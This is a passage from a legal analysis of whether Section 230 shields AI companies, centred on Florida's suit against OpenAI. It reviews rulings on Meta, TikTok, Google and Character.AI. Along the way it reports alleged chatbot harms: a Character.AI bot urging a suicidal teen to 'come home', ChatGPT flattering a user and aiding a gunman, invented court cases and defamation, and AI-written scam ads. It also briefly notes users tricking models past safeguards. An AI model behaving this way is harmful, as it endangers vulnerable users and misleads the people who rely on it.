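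The Ninth Circuit let the case proceed because the parents relied on a manufacturer's duty to take reasonable care to make its product safe, which is separate from publishing. Snap could have removed the filter or changed its reward system without reviewing or deleting any user's messages. Snap also created the filter and the reward system itself, so they did not come from "another" provider. But the parents could not hold Snap liable for other users' photos of themselves speeding, even if those photos had encouraged the boys.

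*Lemmon* was an easy case in one respect, because a speed filter is dangerous whatever else the user looks at, whereas a feed of dull videos does little harm. State attorneys general have nevertheless applied *Lemmon*'s reasoning to feeds.

In Kentucky, the attorney general sued TikTok under the state's consumer protection law over five features:

- algorithms that choose each user's videos
- endless scrolling
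- videos that play automatically
- likes and comments
- push notifications

The complaint expressly disclaimed any liability based on what users' videos contained. In February 2026, Judge Kathryn Gabhart of the Scott Circuit Court refused to dismiss the case (*Order Denying Defendant's Motion to Dismiss*, 2026). She found that the state was challenging TikTok's own design and advertising, so Section 230 did not require dismissal "at this stage". She also rejected TikTok's First Amendment defense for the time being. She accepted that choosing videos by algorithm can be expressive, but wanted more evidence before deciding whether the state's claims interfered with that expression.

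OpenAI's lawyers could find weaknesses in the order. Gabhart cited *Barnes* for the rule that design claims do not treat a platform as a publisher, but that case concerned Yahoo's broken promise, and its negligence claim failed. *Lemmon* would have supported her much better. She also applied Kentucky's forgiving standard, under which a complaint survives if the plaintiff could win on any set of facts it might prove. Her order does show how a state can draft a complaint that avoids Section 230, but Florida could not copy the disclaimer without abandoning a large part of its complaint.

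Two days earlier in California, Judge Beth McGowen had tentatively refused to dismiss the state's case against TikTok over algorithms that keep children scrolling, according to Bloomberg Law's *California's TikTok Child Addiction Suit Gets Boost From Judge* (2026). California judges often issue tentative rulings before hearing argument and may change them afterwards, so this one carries very little legal weight.

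The highest court in Massachusetts issued the most thorough of the 2026 decisions, *Commonwealth vs. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026). The state accused Meta of designing Instagram to make children use it compulsively. It challenged, among other things, the roughly forty kinds of notification that Instagram turns on by default and the short delay Meta allegedly built in before new posts appear, which the state compared to a slot machine. It also said Meta had failed to invest in effective ways of keeping out children under 13.

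Meta argued that decisions about how, when and to whom to show posts are a publisher's decisions, and several federal appeals courts have read Section 230 that way. The Massachusetts judges looked instead at the meaning of "publisher" in defamation law, where a claim treats a defendant as a publisher if the defendant passed information to others and the plaintiff wants to hold the defendant responsible for the content of that information. The state's claims did not seek to hold Meta responsible for the content of posts, because a notification at two in the morning can disturb a child's sleep whatever the post is about.

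Goldman, in *With Opinions Like This, Congress Doesn't Need to Repeal Section 230*, objects that the court has severely limited the statute in Massachusetts and may have eliminated it there. His worry has some force, because nearly any complaint about harmful posts can be rewritten as a complaint about the feature that displayed them. Judges will have to examine the substance of each claim, not just its label. In May, a Massachusetts trial judge applied the ruling to TikTok and let the state's suit proceed, according to Insurance Journal's *TikTok Must Face Massachusetts Lawsuit Alleging It Harms Young Users* (2026).

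A Florida judge who wanted to follow Massachusetts would first have to deal with a sentence from *Zeran*, quoted in *Medytox*, that bars suits over a publisher's "traditional editorial functions", such as deciding whether to publish, withdraw or alter content. Read alone, the sentence favors Meta's view. But the Massachusetts judges pointed out that Zeran was suing over harm from defamatory messages, so the Fourth Circuit never had to consider a feature that caused harm regardless of the message. A judge could distinguish *Doe* in the same way, because the mother's case against AOL was based entirely on Russell's messages.

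### Florida's own suit against Meta

A Florida judge has heard this argument in a case that the same attorney general's office brought under the same statute, FDUTPA. The state sued Meta in Pasco County in December 2024, alleging that endless scrolling, autoplay and other features keep children on Facebook and Instagram and harm them. Judge Alicia Polk refused to dismiss the case in October 2025, as WUSF (2025) reported. Her order does not bind a judge in Highlands County, but it is the closest example of a Florida trial court handling these claims.

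Meta then petitioned the Second District Court of Appeal, arguing that the features reflect its editorial choices, that the First Amendment protects those choices, and that Section 230 gives it immunity from the suit itself, according to the News Service of Florida's *Meta seeks to scuttle state's lawsuit*. Florida refused to join a settlement of about $17 billion between Meta and other attorneys general. It later asked a state court to make Meta verify ages and curb addictive features, arguing that the settlement proved Meta could do so, according to Law360's *Florida AG Seeks To Force Meta To Curb Addictive Features*.

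### Where Section 230 still defeats a design claim

In *M.P. v. Meta Platforms* (2025), the Fourth Circuit reached the opposite result from the Massachusetts court. M.P.'s father, the pastor Clementa Pinckney, was one of nine people a white supremacist murdered at a church in Charleston, South Carolina, in 2015. She alleged that Facebook helped radicalize the killer because its algorithm promotes extreme posts that hold people's attention. Her lawyers pleaded the case as product liability, with the algorithm as the defective product.

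The judges held that Section 230 barred those claims. They reasoned that arranging and recommending other people's posts is part of publishing them, whether an editor or an algorithm does it. M.P. also could not explain why the algorithm was dangerous without saying that it favored one kind of content over another. The Massachusetts judges quoted this passage and saw no conflict with their own ruling, because M.P.'s complaint was about racist posts, while Massachusetts had challenged features that could hurt children regardless of the content shown.

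The Ninth Circuit, which decided *Lemmon*, makes a similar distinction. In April 2026 it upheld the dismissal of a suit alleging that anti-Rohingya posts on Facebook had incited attacks on villages in Myanmar. Section 230 applied because other people had written the posts, according to Mealey's *9th Circuit Affirms Dismissal Of Class Suit Against Meta Over Facebook Content* (2026). The trial judge in the national litigation against Meta has made much the same distinction, letting most claims proceed but finding that Section 230 protected some features because they involved publishing users' posts.

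If a court decided that ChatGPT's replies came from another provider, *M.P.* would be OpenAI's best precedent against the parts of the state's design defect count that depend on what ChatGPT said. It would help much less against a claim about the memory feature.

OpenAI may also point out that the Fourth Circuit decided both *M.P.* and *Zeran*, whose reasoning is now part of Florida law. That does not make *M.P.* binding, because the Florida Supreme Court did not commit itself to following the Fourth Circuit's later decisions when it adopted *Zeran* in 2001.

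### A defense to liability or an immunity from suit

Courts also disagree about when a company can appeal after a trial judge rejects its Section 230 defense. In federal court, a party usually gets one appeal, after the case ends. There is an exception, the collateral order doctrine, for a ruling that meets three conditions:

1. It settles the disputed question conclusively.
2. The question is important and completely separate from the merits of the case.
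3. An appeal after final judgment would come too late to protect the right at stake.

The label matters because of the third condition. An official with immunity from suit has a right not to stand trial, and a trial destroys that right even if the official wins. If a company with only a defense to liability loses at trial, an appeals court can still overturn the judgment.

On August 10, 2026, the Ninth Circuit treated Section 230 as only a defense because the judges found nothing in the statute that creates a right to avoid trial. They wrote that Congress knows how to create such a right, and cited a law on public health emergencies that makes certain people "immune from suit and liability". The House version of Section 230 had only the sentence letting states enforce consistent laws. Congress added the sentence barring inconsistent suits later, as part of what a congressional report called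 "minor modifications", and the judges doubted that it would have created a right to avoid trial in such an offhand way.

Meta also failed to meet the other two conditions. The trial judge had left herself free to reconsider, so her ruling was not conclusive. The question was also not separate from the merits, because a court cannot decide whether a claim treats Meta as a publisher without examining what the plaintiffs say Meta did wrong.

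The ruling changes the timing of appeals in the western states but not the reach of Section 230. A company there can still ask the trial judge for permission to appeal early, but the judge in this litigation had already refused Meta once. The Ninth Circuit also declined to delay the first trial in Oakland, California, where jury selection was two days away, according to The Next Web's *The Ninth Circuit let 2,400 addiction lawsuits proceed without touching Section 230* (2026). EPIC, a privacy group that filed a brief in the case, defends the usual rule against early appeals, arguing that companies could otherwise drag out a suit by appealing every decision separately.

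EFF argues that the judges ignored part of the statute's text. If "no liability may be imposed" already protects a company from losing, then "no cause of action may be brought" should add something, most naturally protection from the suit itself. EFF worries less about Meta than about community message boards and people who host comments on a blog. These smaller hosts cannot afford years of litigation, so they may delete lawful posts after receiving just a threatening letter.

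The Massachusetts court had accepted the textual argument four months earlier and let Meta appeal immediately. It noted that the highest courts of Texas and New Hampshire read the provision the same way. But the phrase still has an effect under the Ninth Circuit's reading, because it can cover suits for injunctions, which is how the Florida judges used it in *Medytox*. EFF's point about small websites is stronger, though it is an argument about what Congress should have wanted. An early appeal also does not always help the defendant. Meta's appeal in Massachusetts produced a precedent against it that covers the whole state.

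### Could OpenAI appeal early in Florida?

If the Highlands County judge rejects OpenAI's Section 230 defense, the company probably has no right to an immediate appeal under Florida's own rules.

Florida also makes most parties wait for a final judgment before appealing. Rule 9.130 of the state's appellate rules lists the exceptions, and the Florida Supreme Court has added several types of immunity to the list. A 2020 order, *In re: Amendments to Florida Rule of Appellate Procedure 9.130*, covers sovereign immunity and immunity from federal civil rights claims, among others. The court has since added immunity under the state's Stand Your Ground self-defense law. None of these immunity exceptions covers Section 230.

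OpenAI could instead do what Meta did in Pasco County and petition for certiorari, a writ that lets an appeals court step in before a case ends. The Florida Supreme Court's *Vericker v. Powell* (2025) shows how hard it is to get. In that case, a blogger sued for defamation by a village attorney sought immediate review under Florida's anti-SLAPP law, which is directed against suits that target free speech. A party seeking certiorari must show a serious departure from the law and harm that no later appeal could repair. The cost and trouble of defending a lawsuit do not normally count as such harm.

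The blogger argued that the anti-SLAPP law gave him something like immunity from suit. The justices found neither the word "immunity" nor an equivalent in the law's text. They assumed, without deciding, that a true immunity statute could be enough for certiorari. OpenAI would therefore emphasize the phrase "no cause of action may be brought" and the statement in *Doe* that Section 230 bars "any actions". The state would reply that Section 230(c)(1) doesn't use the word "immunity" and that the Ninth Circuit found that it provides only a defense.

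Even if OpenAI won that argument, it would still have to show a serious legal error, which would be difficult because there is no controlling Florida decision on whether Section 230 covers text that a chatbot composes. An appeals court can also reject such a petition because the harm is repairable, without reaching Section 230. A win for the state over Meta, such as the one WORLD's *Florida receives court win in battle against Meta* (2026) reported in early November, may therefore reveal little about the defense.

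OpenAI could get an early appeal in two other ways. After *Vericker*, the Florida Supreme Court amended Rule 9.130 to allow immediate appeals from orders denying anti-SLAPP motions. OpenAI could file such a motion, but it would have to show that the state's suit has no merit and that the state sued primarily because of protected speech on a public issue. If the motion failed, OpenAI could owe the state's legal fees for it. The state's request for a temporary injunction may offer a better chance, because Rule 9.130 also allows immediate appeals from orders granting one. To get the injunction, the state must show that it is likely to win, so an appeal could bring Section 230 before the Sixth District much sooner.

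The U.S. Supreme Court could also decide what it means to treat a service as a publisher. Meta asked the Court to do so in August 2026, when it sought review of a Nevada ruling (*Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, 2026). A decision would bind the Highlands County judge, but it might not settle who counts as the provider of a chatbot's words.

### Whose words caused the harm

In all of these cases, any harmful words came from users. Russell wrote the chat-room advertisements in *Doe*, and Zeran never disputed that someone other than AOL had written the T-shirt notices. A forum member wrote the posts in *Medytox*, and Facebook users wrote the extremist posts in *M.P.* TikTok and Instagram built the features the states attack, but users made most of the videos and pictures those features deliver. *Lemmon* is slightly different because the parents did not rely on harmful words.

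The judges therefore focused mainly on the second part of the Section 230 test, whether a claim treats the company as a publisher. Plaintiffs needed design claims because they could not argue that Meta or TikTok had written what users posted. Florida can argue that OpenAI wrote the content at issue, and courts have begun to consider similar arguments in cases about advertisements that AI tools help write.

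Florida's attorney general's office has long said that Section 230 "only covers third-party speech". It used those words in *AG Moody Takes Action Against Facebook to Fight Human Trafficking*, when it supported a suit against Facebook over sex trafficking. If the Highlands County judge finds that ChatGPT's replies are OpenAI's own information, *Doe* and *Medytox* will not protect the company from claims about them, and the state will not need *Lemmon* to get past Section 230. If the judge finds that the replies came from someone else, *Doe* will fully apply. The state would then have to rely on its data collection claim, OpenAI's own advertising, and features such as memory and the missing age check.

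## Bouck v. Meta, Starbuck v. Google and other 2026 rulings on AI-written content

On March 24, 2026, a federal judge in California refused to dismiss *Bouck v. Meta Platforms*, a suit over fraudulent advertisements that Meta's AI tools had allegedly helped to write. The case doesn't involve chatbots, but it bears on Florida's suit because the judge had to consider who creates a sentence when a model writes it from a user's idea.

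### The stock scam and Meta's advertising tools

The plaintiffs lost money on China Liberal Education Holdings, a Chinese penny stock. Scammers ran advertisements for investment groups on Facebook and Instagram. Anyone who clicked was sent to a WhatsApp group, where the scammers persuaded people to buy shares that became nearly worthless. One advertisement seemed to show Kevin O'Leary of the television show *Shark Tank*. *Meta's AI assistance to advertisers defeats Section 230, court says*, by the law professor Tushnet (2026), describes another that used the name of Savita Subramanian, a senior strategist at Bank of America, and claimed daily returns of 30% to 40%.

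The plaintiffs argued that Meta had helped make the advertisements through three tools, which Chief Judge Richard Seeborg described in his order. Nobody claimed that Meta had thought up the fraud. The Volokh Conspiracy's *No § 230 Immunity for Meta's AI-Generated Ads* (2026) reproduces long passages from the order.

- Flexible Format chooses the images, layout and placement that Meta predicts will perform best.
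- Dynamic Creative takes the advertiser's own pictures, video and text and recombines them for different viewers.
- Advantage+ Creative uses generative AI to write variations of the text, alter images and add buttons, such as a link to a WhatsApp group.

According to the complaint, the scammers used these tools to produce an array of advertisements, including at least 86 versions featuring Subramanian.

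Seeborg began with the words "in whole or in part" in the definition of an information content provider. If Meta was involved enough in making the advertisements, they came from both Meta and the scammers, and Section 230 would not protect Meta. To decide how much involvement is enough, he applied the Ninth Circuit's material contribution test, under which a website helps develop unlawful content if it "contributes materially to the alleged illegality of the conduct".

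American Banker traces this standard to the 2008 *Roommates.com* decision. The housing site in that case lost its protection for its menus but kept it for a blank box where subscribers could add comments. Some subscribers wrote discriminatory comments there, but the site had done nothing to cause this. Every website helps its users publish their posts, so the test is whether the site helped make them unlawful. The judges gave the example of an editor who makes a message defamatory by deleting the word "not" from a statement that someone did not steal a piece of art.

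In *Bouck*, the advertisements were unlawful because of the false statements that got people to click, and the plaintiffs alleged that Meta's AI had written some of those statements. Seeborg relied on an experiment by a Reuters journalist, who told Advantage+ Creative that he wanted an advertisement asking whether people were interested in making 10% a week. The tool produced versions of that question and added other lines, including one that offered "steady weekly income with our proven system", although the journalist had never mentioned a proven system.

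Meta replied that its tools were neutral and that the scammers had supplied everything offensive. Seeborg accepted that the software would not have produced such language "without the inspiration from the scammers" but concluded that the language "is still the creation of Meta". He also rejected Meta's reliance on *Carafano v. Metrosplash*, a 2003 Ninth Circuit case in which a dating site had supplied a questionnaire but an impostor had filled in the answers to create a fake profile of an actress.

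### Forrest and Suddeth

Seeborg could draw on an earlier ruling from the same federal district, *Forrest v. Meta Platforms* (2024). The Australian mining billionaire Andrew Forrest had sued over advertisements in which scammers used his likeness to sell bogus cryptocurrency investments. He alleged that Meta "produces" advertisements from basic material that the scammers feed into its automated systems, according to Goldman's *Court Revives Lawsuit Against Facebook Over Scammy Crypto Ads*. Judge P. Casey Pitts found a factual dispute over whether the tools were neutral or contributed to the content themselves (CEB, 2024), and he let the case continue.

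The allegations in *Forrest* were mostly about optimizing how an advertisement looked. Seeborg thought the *Bouck* plaintiffs had a stronger case because they also alleged that Meta's AI had generated text and images. The parties in *Forrest* are still disputing the evidence. In August 2026, Pitts ruled that Meta had destroyed essential data or let it be erased, according to B360's *US judge rules Meta hid evidence in Australian tycoon fake ad case* (2026).

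Seeborg ruled for Meta in a companion case, *Suddeth v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), on the same day as *Bouck*. The plaintiffs were financial professionals whose names and faces scammers had used to promote penny stocks. The complaint said that the scammers uploaded the false material themselves and that Meta's algorithms then spread it. Seeborg called this "nothing more than an averment of facilitation". Section 230 applied because Meta's targeting tools worked the same way for honest and dishonest advertisers.

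The two orders are useful to compare because they involved the same judge, defendant and type of fraud. The plaintiffs in *Bouck* alleged that Meta's software had written part of the fraudulent content, while those in *Suddeth* alleged only that it had delivered such content.

OpenAI can also cite *Suddeth*, because the claims Seeborg dismissed included one under FDUTPA, the Florida statute behind four of the state's ten counts. The plaintiffs argued that this claim concerned Meta's own misrepresentations and omissions about safety, and so did not depend on its role as a publisher. Seeborg disagreed, following a Ninth Circuit case about the dating app Grindr, and held that a service has no duty to warn people merely because others use it for illegal purposes. A company can't be sure of the same result when its own model wrote the dangerous words, and the Grindr rule does not fit an advertisement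 in which OpenAI itself calls ChatGPT safe. But the order shows that bringing a claim under a consumer protection statute will not save it if the harm comes from someone else's content.

### How far Bouck goes

Section 230 is an affirmative defense, so Meta had to show that it applied. The plaintiffs could survive a motion to dismiss by pleading facts that raised a genuine dispute about that. Seeborg held that they had done so, without finding that Meta wrote anything, and added that Meta would lose the defense if the evidence supported their allegations.

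That evidence might have been hard to find. The Reuters experiment showed what Advantage+ Creative could do, but it did not identify any sentence that Meta's AI had composed in the actual scam advertisements. Florida has less of a problem because a ChatGPT transcript shows which sentences the user typed and which the model produced.

On June 11, before anyone had to prove authorship, Seeborg dismissed the case under the Securities Litigation Uniform Standards Act of 1998, which blocks many state-law class actions over false statements connected with buying securities. Meta argued that if it had helped write the advertisements, as the plaintiffs said, then they were suing over Meta's own false statements about a stock. Seeborg agreed. In *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*, Goldman (2026) calls this a "switcheroo", in which the argument that gets a plaintiff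 past Section 230 causes the case to fail on other grounds. In July, another judge in the district applied the same law to two similar suits, *Daigneau* and *Irving*.

The securities law has no bearing on Florida's suit, and Seeborg did not withdraw his March reasoning in June. But the March order is an early ruling by one trial judge in a case the plaintiffs went on to lose. Other judges in his district do not have to follow it, and neither does the judge in Highlands County. The Florida judge also does not have to use the Ninth Circuit's test, although the words "in whole or in part" raise much the same question under any test.

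*Bouck* also involved a different kind of tool. An advertiser who uses Advantage+ Creative is a third party with its own purpose and pays to show the result to other people. ChatGPT's reply goes directly to the person who asked, without anyone else approving it first, which makes it harder for OpenAI to attribute the content to another provider. On the other hand, Meta built its tool to make advertisements more persuasive, whereas people use ChatGPT for many purposes, from recipes to legal research, and often supply much of the content themselves.

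Lawyers disagree about how much Seeborg decided. Goldman suggests the order could be read to mean that Section 230 covers only exact copies of material from the user or the model's index, not anything new that a model writes. The lawyers Baran, Kim and Halberstadter consider the order unprecedented because Seeborg treated Meta as a possible creator of the text rather than only a material contributor. They worry that a creator may be directly liable without proof of knowledge or intent, which a plaintiff must show to hold a company liable as an accomplice. Their concern is reasonable for false advertising law, but losing Section 230 only removes a defense. The *Bouck* plaintiffs sued Meta for aiding and abetting fraud, so they still had to plead that it knew of the fraud.

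Seeborg's treatment of knowledge could matter to Florida too, because the state accuses OpenAI and Altman of consciously disregarding danger. Meta argued that it did not know what was in the advertisements because automated software had reviewed them. Seeborg found this "confounding", since Meta had chosen to use software for the job. He added that Meta might have acquired knowledge as soon as a scammer typed the request into its AI tool. By the same reasoning, a company might know about a dangerous conversation because its model processed it. Tushnet objects that Meta had no specific knowledge in any ordinary sense, and that the ruling penalizes a company for using automated review instead of none. Goldman thinks the question of when a machine "knows" something deserved much more careful treatment. Both criticisms have merit, and the passage is too brief to be very persuasive in a case about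 violence or suicide.

### Starbuck v. Google

On July 24, four months after *Bouck*, Judge Meghan Adams of a Delaware state court refused to dismiss a defamation suit against Google over statements that came from chatbots. Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist and filmmaker, alleged that Google's AI tools had falsely told people that he was a rapist, had a criminal record and had taken part in the January 6 riot at the Capitol. The opinion in *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Adams, 2026) goes through 22 such statements from August to October 2025. Google did not contend that any of them was true.

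The decision is easy to mistake for a ruling that Section 230 does not protect chatbots. Section 230 appears nowhere in the 36-page opinion. Google raised three arguments:

1. Starbuck had not properly alleged damages.
2. He had not alleged that anyone else received the statements.
3. He had not alleged actual malice, the fault standard from *Sullivan*.

Adams rejected all three under ordinary defamation law and wrote that the motion did not require "a deep dive" into the new issues that AI raises. Google assumed, for this motion only, that an AI system's output "can be defamatory". That assumption did not cover who provides a chatbot's words. A defendant that loses a motion to dismiss can usually still plead an affirmative defense in its answer, so the opinion does not stop Google from raising Section 230 later.

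Delaware's pleading standard also helped Starbuck. A complaint survives there if success is conceivable, which is a lower bar than the plausibility that federal courts require. To show how many people had seen the statements, Starbuck relied on Google's chatbot, which had told him that it gave false information about him to 2,843,917 users. Google pointed out that he was asking the court to believe a system that he accused of constant lying. Applying the Delaware standard, Adams replied that the figure might be right and that she could not assume otherwise before the parties had exchanged evidence. A chatbot's account of its own usage is weak evidence because the model can invent the figure, so Starbuck will need stronger proof at trial.

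Two other parts of the opinion could help Florida. Google cited *Walters*, the Georgia defamation case that OpenAI won partly because of its warnings to users. Adams noted that the Georgia judge had ruled after the parties exchanged evidence about which warnings the reader saw, and she had no such record. OpenAI will face the same difficulty if it relies on its disclaimers in a motion to dismiss. Starbuck had sent Google's lawyers two letters before any of the 22 statements appeared, and Adams held that the letters could support a finding that the people responsible knew about the problem and did nothing. Florida similarly argues that OpenAI ignored its own safety staff, though its counts do not require actual malice.

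### Other suits, and why companies leave Section 230 out

The best-known chatbot suits have produced little law on Section 230, for varied reasons.

- **OpenAI, defamation.** OpenAI won *Walters* in 2025 without invoking the statute, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?*
- **Character.AI, suicides.** This company offers chatbots that play characters. It had not claimed Section 230 as a defense when Fortune (2025) covered the litigation. Settlements then seemed likely in *Garcia* and *Montoya*, two suits over minors who killed themselves, as Calvert (2026), in *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues*, reported. A settlement leaves no ruling behind.
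- **OpenAI, wrongful death.** In April 2026, Seeborg refused to dismiss or pause a federal suit over ChatGPT's alleged role in two deaths. He ruled that parallel state cases would not resolve all of its claims, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). That ground has nothing to do with who wrote ChatGPT's replies.
- **xAI, sexual images.** Three Tennessee teenagers sued Elon Musk's company in California, alleging that its chatbot Grok had turned photographs of them into child sexual abuse material. Miller (2026), in *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors could test limits*, expected the case to test Section 230. Other Grok suits spent the summer on where they belonged. xAI was trying to move one from San José to Texas, according to KQED's *Elon Musk's AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit*, and a New York judge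 declined to hold up the transfer of another, according to Mealey's' *Federal Judge Won't Stay Transfer Of Case Targeting Grok's Sexual Images* (2026).

Defendants may cite *Ryan v. X Corp.* (2024), in which the same California federal court held that X kept its Section 230 protection when it used generative AI to moderate users' posts. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026) contrasts this ruling with *Forrest* and *Bouck*, where the AI allegedly changed the content. Writing in August, the firm described AI features that transform or summarize content as an issue "of first impression", meaning that courts have not yet decided it.

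A commentator told Fortune that Character.AI's silence on Section 230 was a kind of recognition that the defense probably fails for chatbots. That is possible, but a company might also omit the defense for tactical reasons. The Institute for Security and Technology asks why OpenAI would have risked a damaging precedent in *Walters* when it could win on ordinary defamation law. Section 230 also fits poorly with a First Amendment defense. To use Section 230, OpenAI must argue that someone else provided ChatGPT's words, but a free speech claim is easier to make if those words reflect OpenAI's own choices. The law allows a defendant to argue both in the alternative, though a judge may notice the tension between them.

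### The argument for covering generated output

OpenAI can start with Section 230's definitions. The statute protects providers of interactive computer services, a term that includes companies that supply "access software". Under subsection (f)(4), that software includes tools that "pick, choose, analyze, or digest content", as well as tools that reorganize or translate it. Congress therefore expected some protected services to process other people's text as well as pass it along. A chatbot that condenses a long article digests content in a fairly literal sense.

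The rest of the argument depends on where a reply comes from. Other people wrote the training text and the web pages, and the user chooses the subject and often the tone, the format and the facts. The logical next step, as Baran and colleagues set it out, is that a generative tool depends on what the user enters and works the same way whether the purpose is lawful or not. Courts in California have called advertising tools neutral for that reason, including a tool that suggested keywords and left the choice to the advertiser.

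A company also cannot foresee each reply, as Brown notes about Google's Gemini. Brown warns that smaller companies might withdraw useful products if Section 230 never applied to generative AI. This is a policy argument, though, and protection under the statute does not depend on whether a provider could predict what it created.

The case for protection is strongest when the user is mostly responsible for the harmful output. Suppose someone types a false accusation against a neighbor and asks ChatGPT to fix the spelling. The model returns new text, but the accusation came from the user. Other users work hard to trick a model into producing what its maker tried to prevent. Jess Miers, a law professor whom Brown interviewed, finds it hard to justify liability when a company has taken reasonable precautions and a user deliberately gets around them.

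Some have suggested that the chatbot itself might be the "other" provider, which would protect the company that built it. That reading fits poorly with a definition limited to a "person or entity". It would also leave the victim with no one to sue, as law professor Eugene Volokh has pointed out.

### The argument against

Section 230 requires that the content come from another provider, and a chatbot's newly written sentences have no such provider unless it is repeating a source. Baughman (2026) argues in *Defamation by chatbot* that producing new text is the whole point of generative AI, since a system that only copied web pages would add little to a search engine. She is Starbuck's lawyer, so she has a stake in the answer.

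She also addresses the claim that chatbots only remix their training text. She adopts Volokh's response that people also write by rearranging words and patterns they have met before, and nobody thinks this excuses them from liability for defamation.

The user's prompt is a harder problem, but the words "in part" largely resolve it. OpenAI has to show that its own system did not help create or develop a reply, so showing that the user helped create it is not enough. Miers sympathizes with companies that users have tricked, but she thinks chatbot makers are at least partial creators because they control how their systems respond. She would like Congress to write a new immunity for generative AI.

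Courts disagree about recommendation algorithms, but their rulings have also given plaintiffs some help. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), the federal appeals court in Philadelphia allowed claims over TikTok's recommendation of a dangerous "Blackout Challenge" video to a child, because it regarded the recommendation as TikTok's own. A New York appeals court took the opposite view in *Patterson v. Meta* (2025), according to Quinn Emanuel. Both cases involved videos or posts made by other people. A plaintiff who can show that the company's software wrote the text therefore does not need to rely on *Anderson*, and *Patterson* gives the company only a weak defense.

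Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested at a 2023 Supreme Court argument that Section 230 would not protect AI chatbots, as GZERO Media notes. His remark is not binding, but it fits the best answer to OpenAI's point about "digesting" content, which is that subsection (f)(4) helps define who may raise the defense. The defense separately requires that the information at issue came from another provider, and a company that qualifies as a service can still be the author of what it publishes.

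Based on the statute's wording, opponents of Section 230 protection have the better case for sentences that a model composes. Their case is weaker when the model only repeated or rephrased harmful material from a web page or the user.

### A quotation, a summary and an invented case

Suppose a homeowner asks ChatGPT about a roofing contractor, and ChatGPT finds a customer's false review online and quotes it word for word: "He took my deposit and never came back." Section 230 should protect OpenAI here, because the customer is another provider and ChatGPT did much the same thing Amazon did with the scarf review in *McCall*. Even under Goldman's broad reading of *Bouck*, Section 230 still covers exact copies.

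The protection covers only the quotation. If ChatGPT introduces it by writing that customers "report a pattern of theft", that statement is new, and a single review does not show a pattern. A quotation with a word missing may also count as new, as in the *Roommates.com* example of the deleted "not".

Now suppose ChatGPT finds and summarizes a newspaper article reporting that prosecutors charged the contractor with fraud and that a jury acquitted him. The reporter has confused him with another man of the same name. ChatGPT writes every sentence of the summary itself but repeats the story accurately, so the error is entirely the newspaper's.

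The material contribution test favors OpenAI here because nothing the model added made the story false, but Goldman's reading of *Bouck* favors the contractor because the text is not a copy. Seeborg did not have to choose between these approaches, since the AI in his case had allegedly written some of the lies. OpenAI could cite *Kimzey v. Yelp*, in which the Ninth Circuit held in 2016 that Yelp did not become the author of its users' reviews by turning their ratings into an overall star score. But a paragraph of prose leaves far more room for error than an average does, and Crowell & Moring warns that even a summary of user reviews may count as new content.

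If ChatGPT leaves out the acquittal, the contractor has a much better claim, because the newspaper said a jury cleared him and only the summary suggests he may be guilty. A judge would have to compare the summary with its source to see this, and the complaint may not include the source. Many disputes over summaries will therefore continue past a motion to dismiss.

OpenAI's Section 230 defense is weakest when ChatGPT invents a court case. Suppose a lawyer asks for a Florida decision on roofing contracts, and ChatGPT makes up a name, a date and a convincing quotation. Florida's complaint describes lawyers who were fined after relying on inventions like this. The user asked for a real case, and no web page contained the invented one. The model learned what citations look like from other people's text, but the format isn't what makes this citation false.

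In *Wolf River Electric v. Google*, a pending Minnesota suit, a solar company alleges that Google's AI Overview showed potential customers a false statement that the state attorney general had sued the company. According to Baughman, the AI Overview cited sources that did not contain the accusation. If that is right, the links don't help Google, because the statement did not come from the cited sources.

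Section 230 would remain a doubtful defense even if the lawyer had asked for a made-up decision for a classroom exercise and then filed it in court, because ChatGPT would still have composed the text. OpenAI would do better to argue that it deceived no one and that the lawyer's own dishonesty caused the harm.

### Where the line is hard to draw

ChatGPT's replies often mix these types. One paragraph may quote a web page, summarize two others and add a conclusion that none of them supports. Section 230 applies to each piece of information rather than to a whole conversation, so OpenAI could be protected for one sentence and open to liability for the next. A plaintiff would then have to show which sentence caused the harm.

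Long conversations make this harder. According to Florida's complaint, ChatGPT praised a mathematical idea that Allan Brooks had supplied. If Brooks then repeated the praise in his next prompt and the model built on it, both would have contributed to the text that followed. In a paper that Brown quotes, Goldman suggested that the law might treat the model and its user as some kind of co-creators, though he saw no clear precedent for this. Co-creation would normally defeat OpenAI's defense, because Section 230 doesn't protect a company from liability for content it created even "in part", but a judge might hesitate if the user had repeatedly pressed for the answer.

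The material contribution test works well when the text itself is unlawful, such as a lie about a contractor or a discriminatory housing requirement, but it is harder to apply to accurate information. Florida alleges that ChatGPT told the Florida State gunman when the student union was busiest. If the answer was true and drawn from public sources, no one can point to anything false or illegal that the model added. OpenAI would argue that other people provided the facts. The state would argue that OpenAI's system composed the reply, and that it was wrong to give it to this user after what he had already typed. *Bouck* and *Starbuck* both concerned false statements, so neither judge had to consider a reply that was accurate but dangerous.

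## Garcia v. Character Technologies: whether chatbot output is speech

The First Amendment can protect OpenAI from claims about ChatGPT's replies only if those replies are speech. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway of the federal court in Orlando became one of the first judges asked whether a chatbot's output is speech, but she declined to decide the question in that case, a suit by a Florida mother whose son had died by suicide.

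### The suit and the defenses

In April 2023, 14-year-old Sewell Setzer III downloaded Character A.I., an app whose chatbots play characters. The app was then rated for ages 12 and up. He talked mostly with characters from *Game of Thrones*, and according to his mother's complaint he was addicted within a couple of months. He quit the basketball team and wrote in a journal that he could not go a day without the chatbot that played Daenerys Targaryen. His parents took away his phone in February 2024. Five days later he found it and asked the Daenerys character what it would say if he could come home right now. The chatbot urged him to come home, and he took his own life moments later.

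His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google. Google had employed the founders before and after they started the company, and had supplied the company with computing power. The defendants moved to dismiss, arguing mainly that the First Amendment barred every claim and that product liability law did not apply because the app was a service.

Conway's 49-page *Order* (US District Court for the Middle District of Florida, 2025) never mentions Section 230, so it is not authority on who provides a chatbot's words. Fortune reported in 2025 that Character.AI had not raised the statute as a defense.

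### What Conway decided about speech

Character Technologies relied on its users' First Amendment rights rather than its own. In a brief quoted in *Lawsuit analyzes First Amendment protection for AI chatbots in civil case* (Bomboy, 2025), the company said that listeners have a right to receive speech, regardless of who or what produced it. Garcia objected that a company cannot assert its customers' rights.

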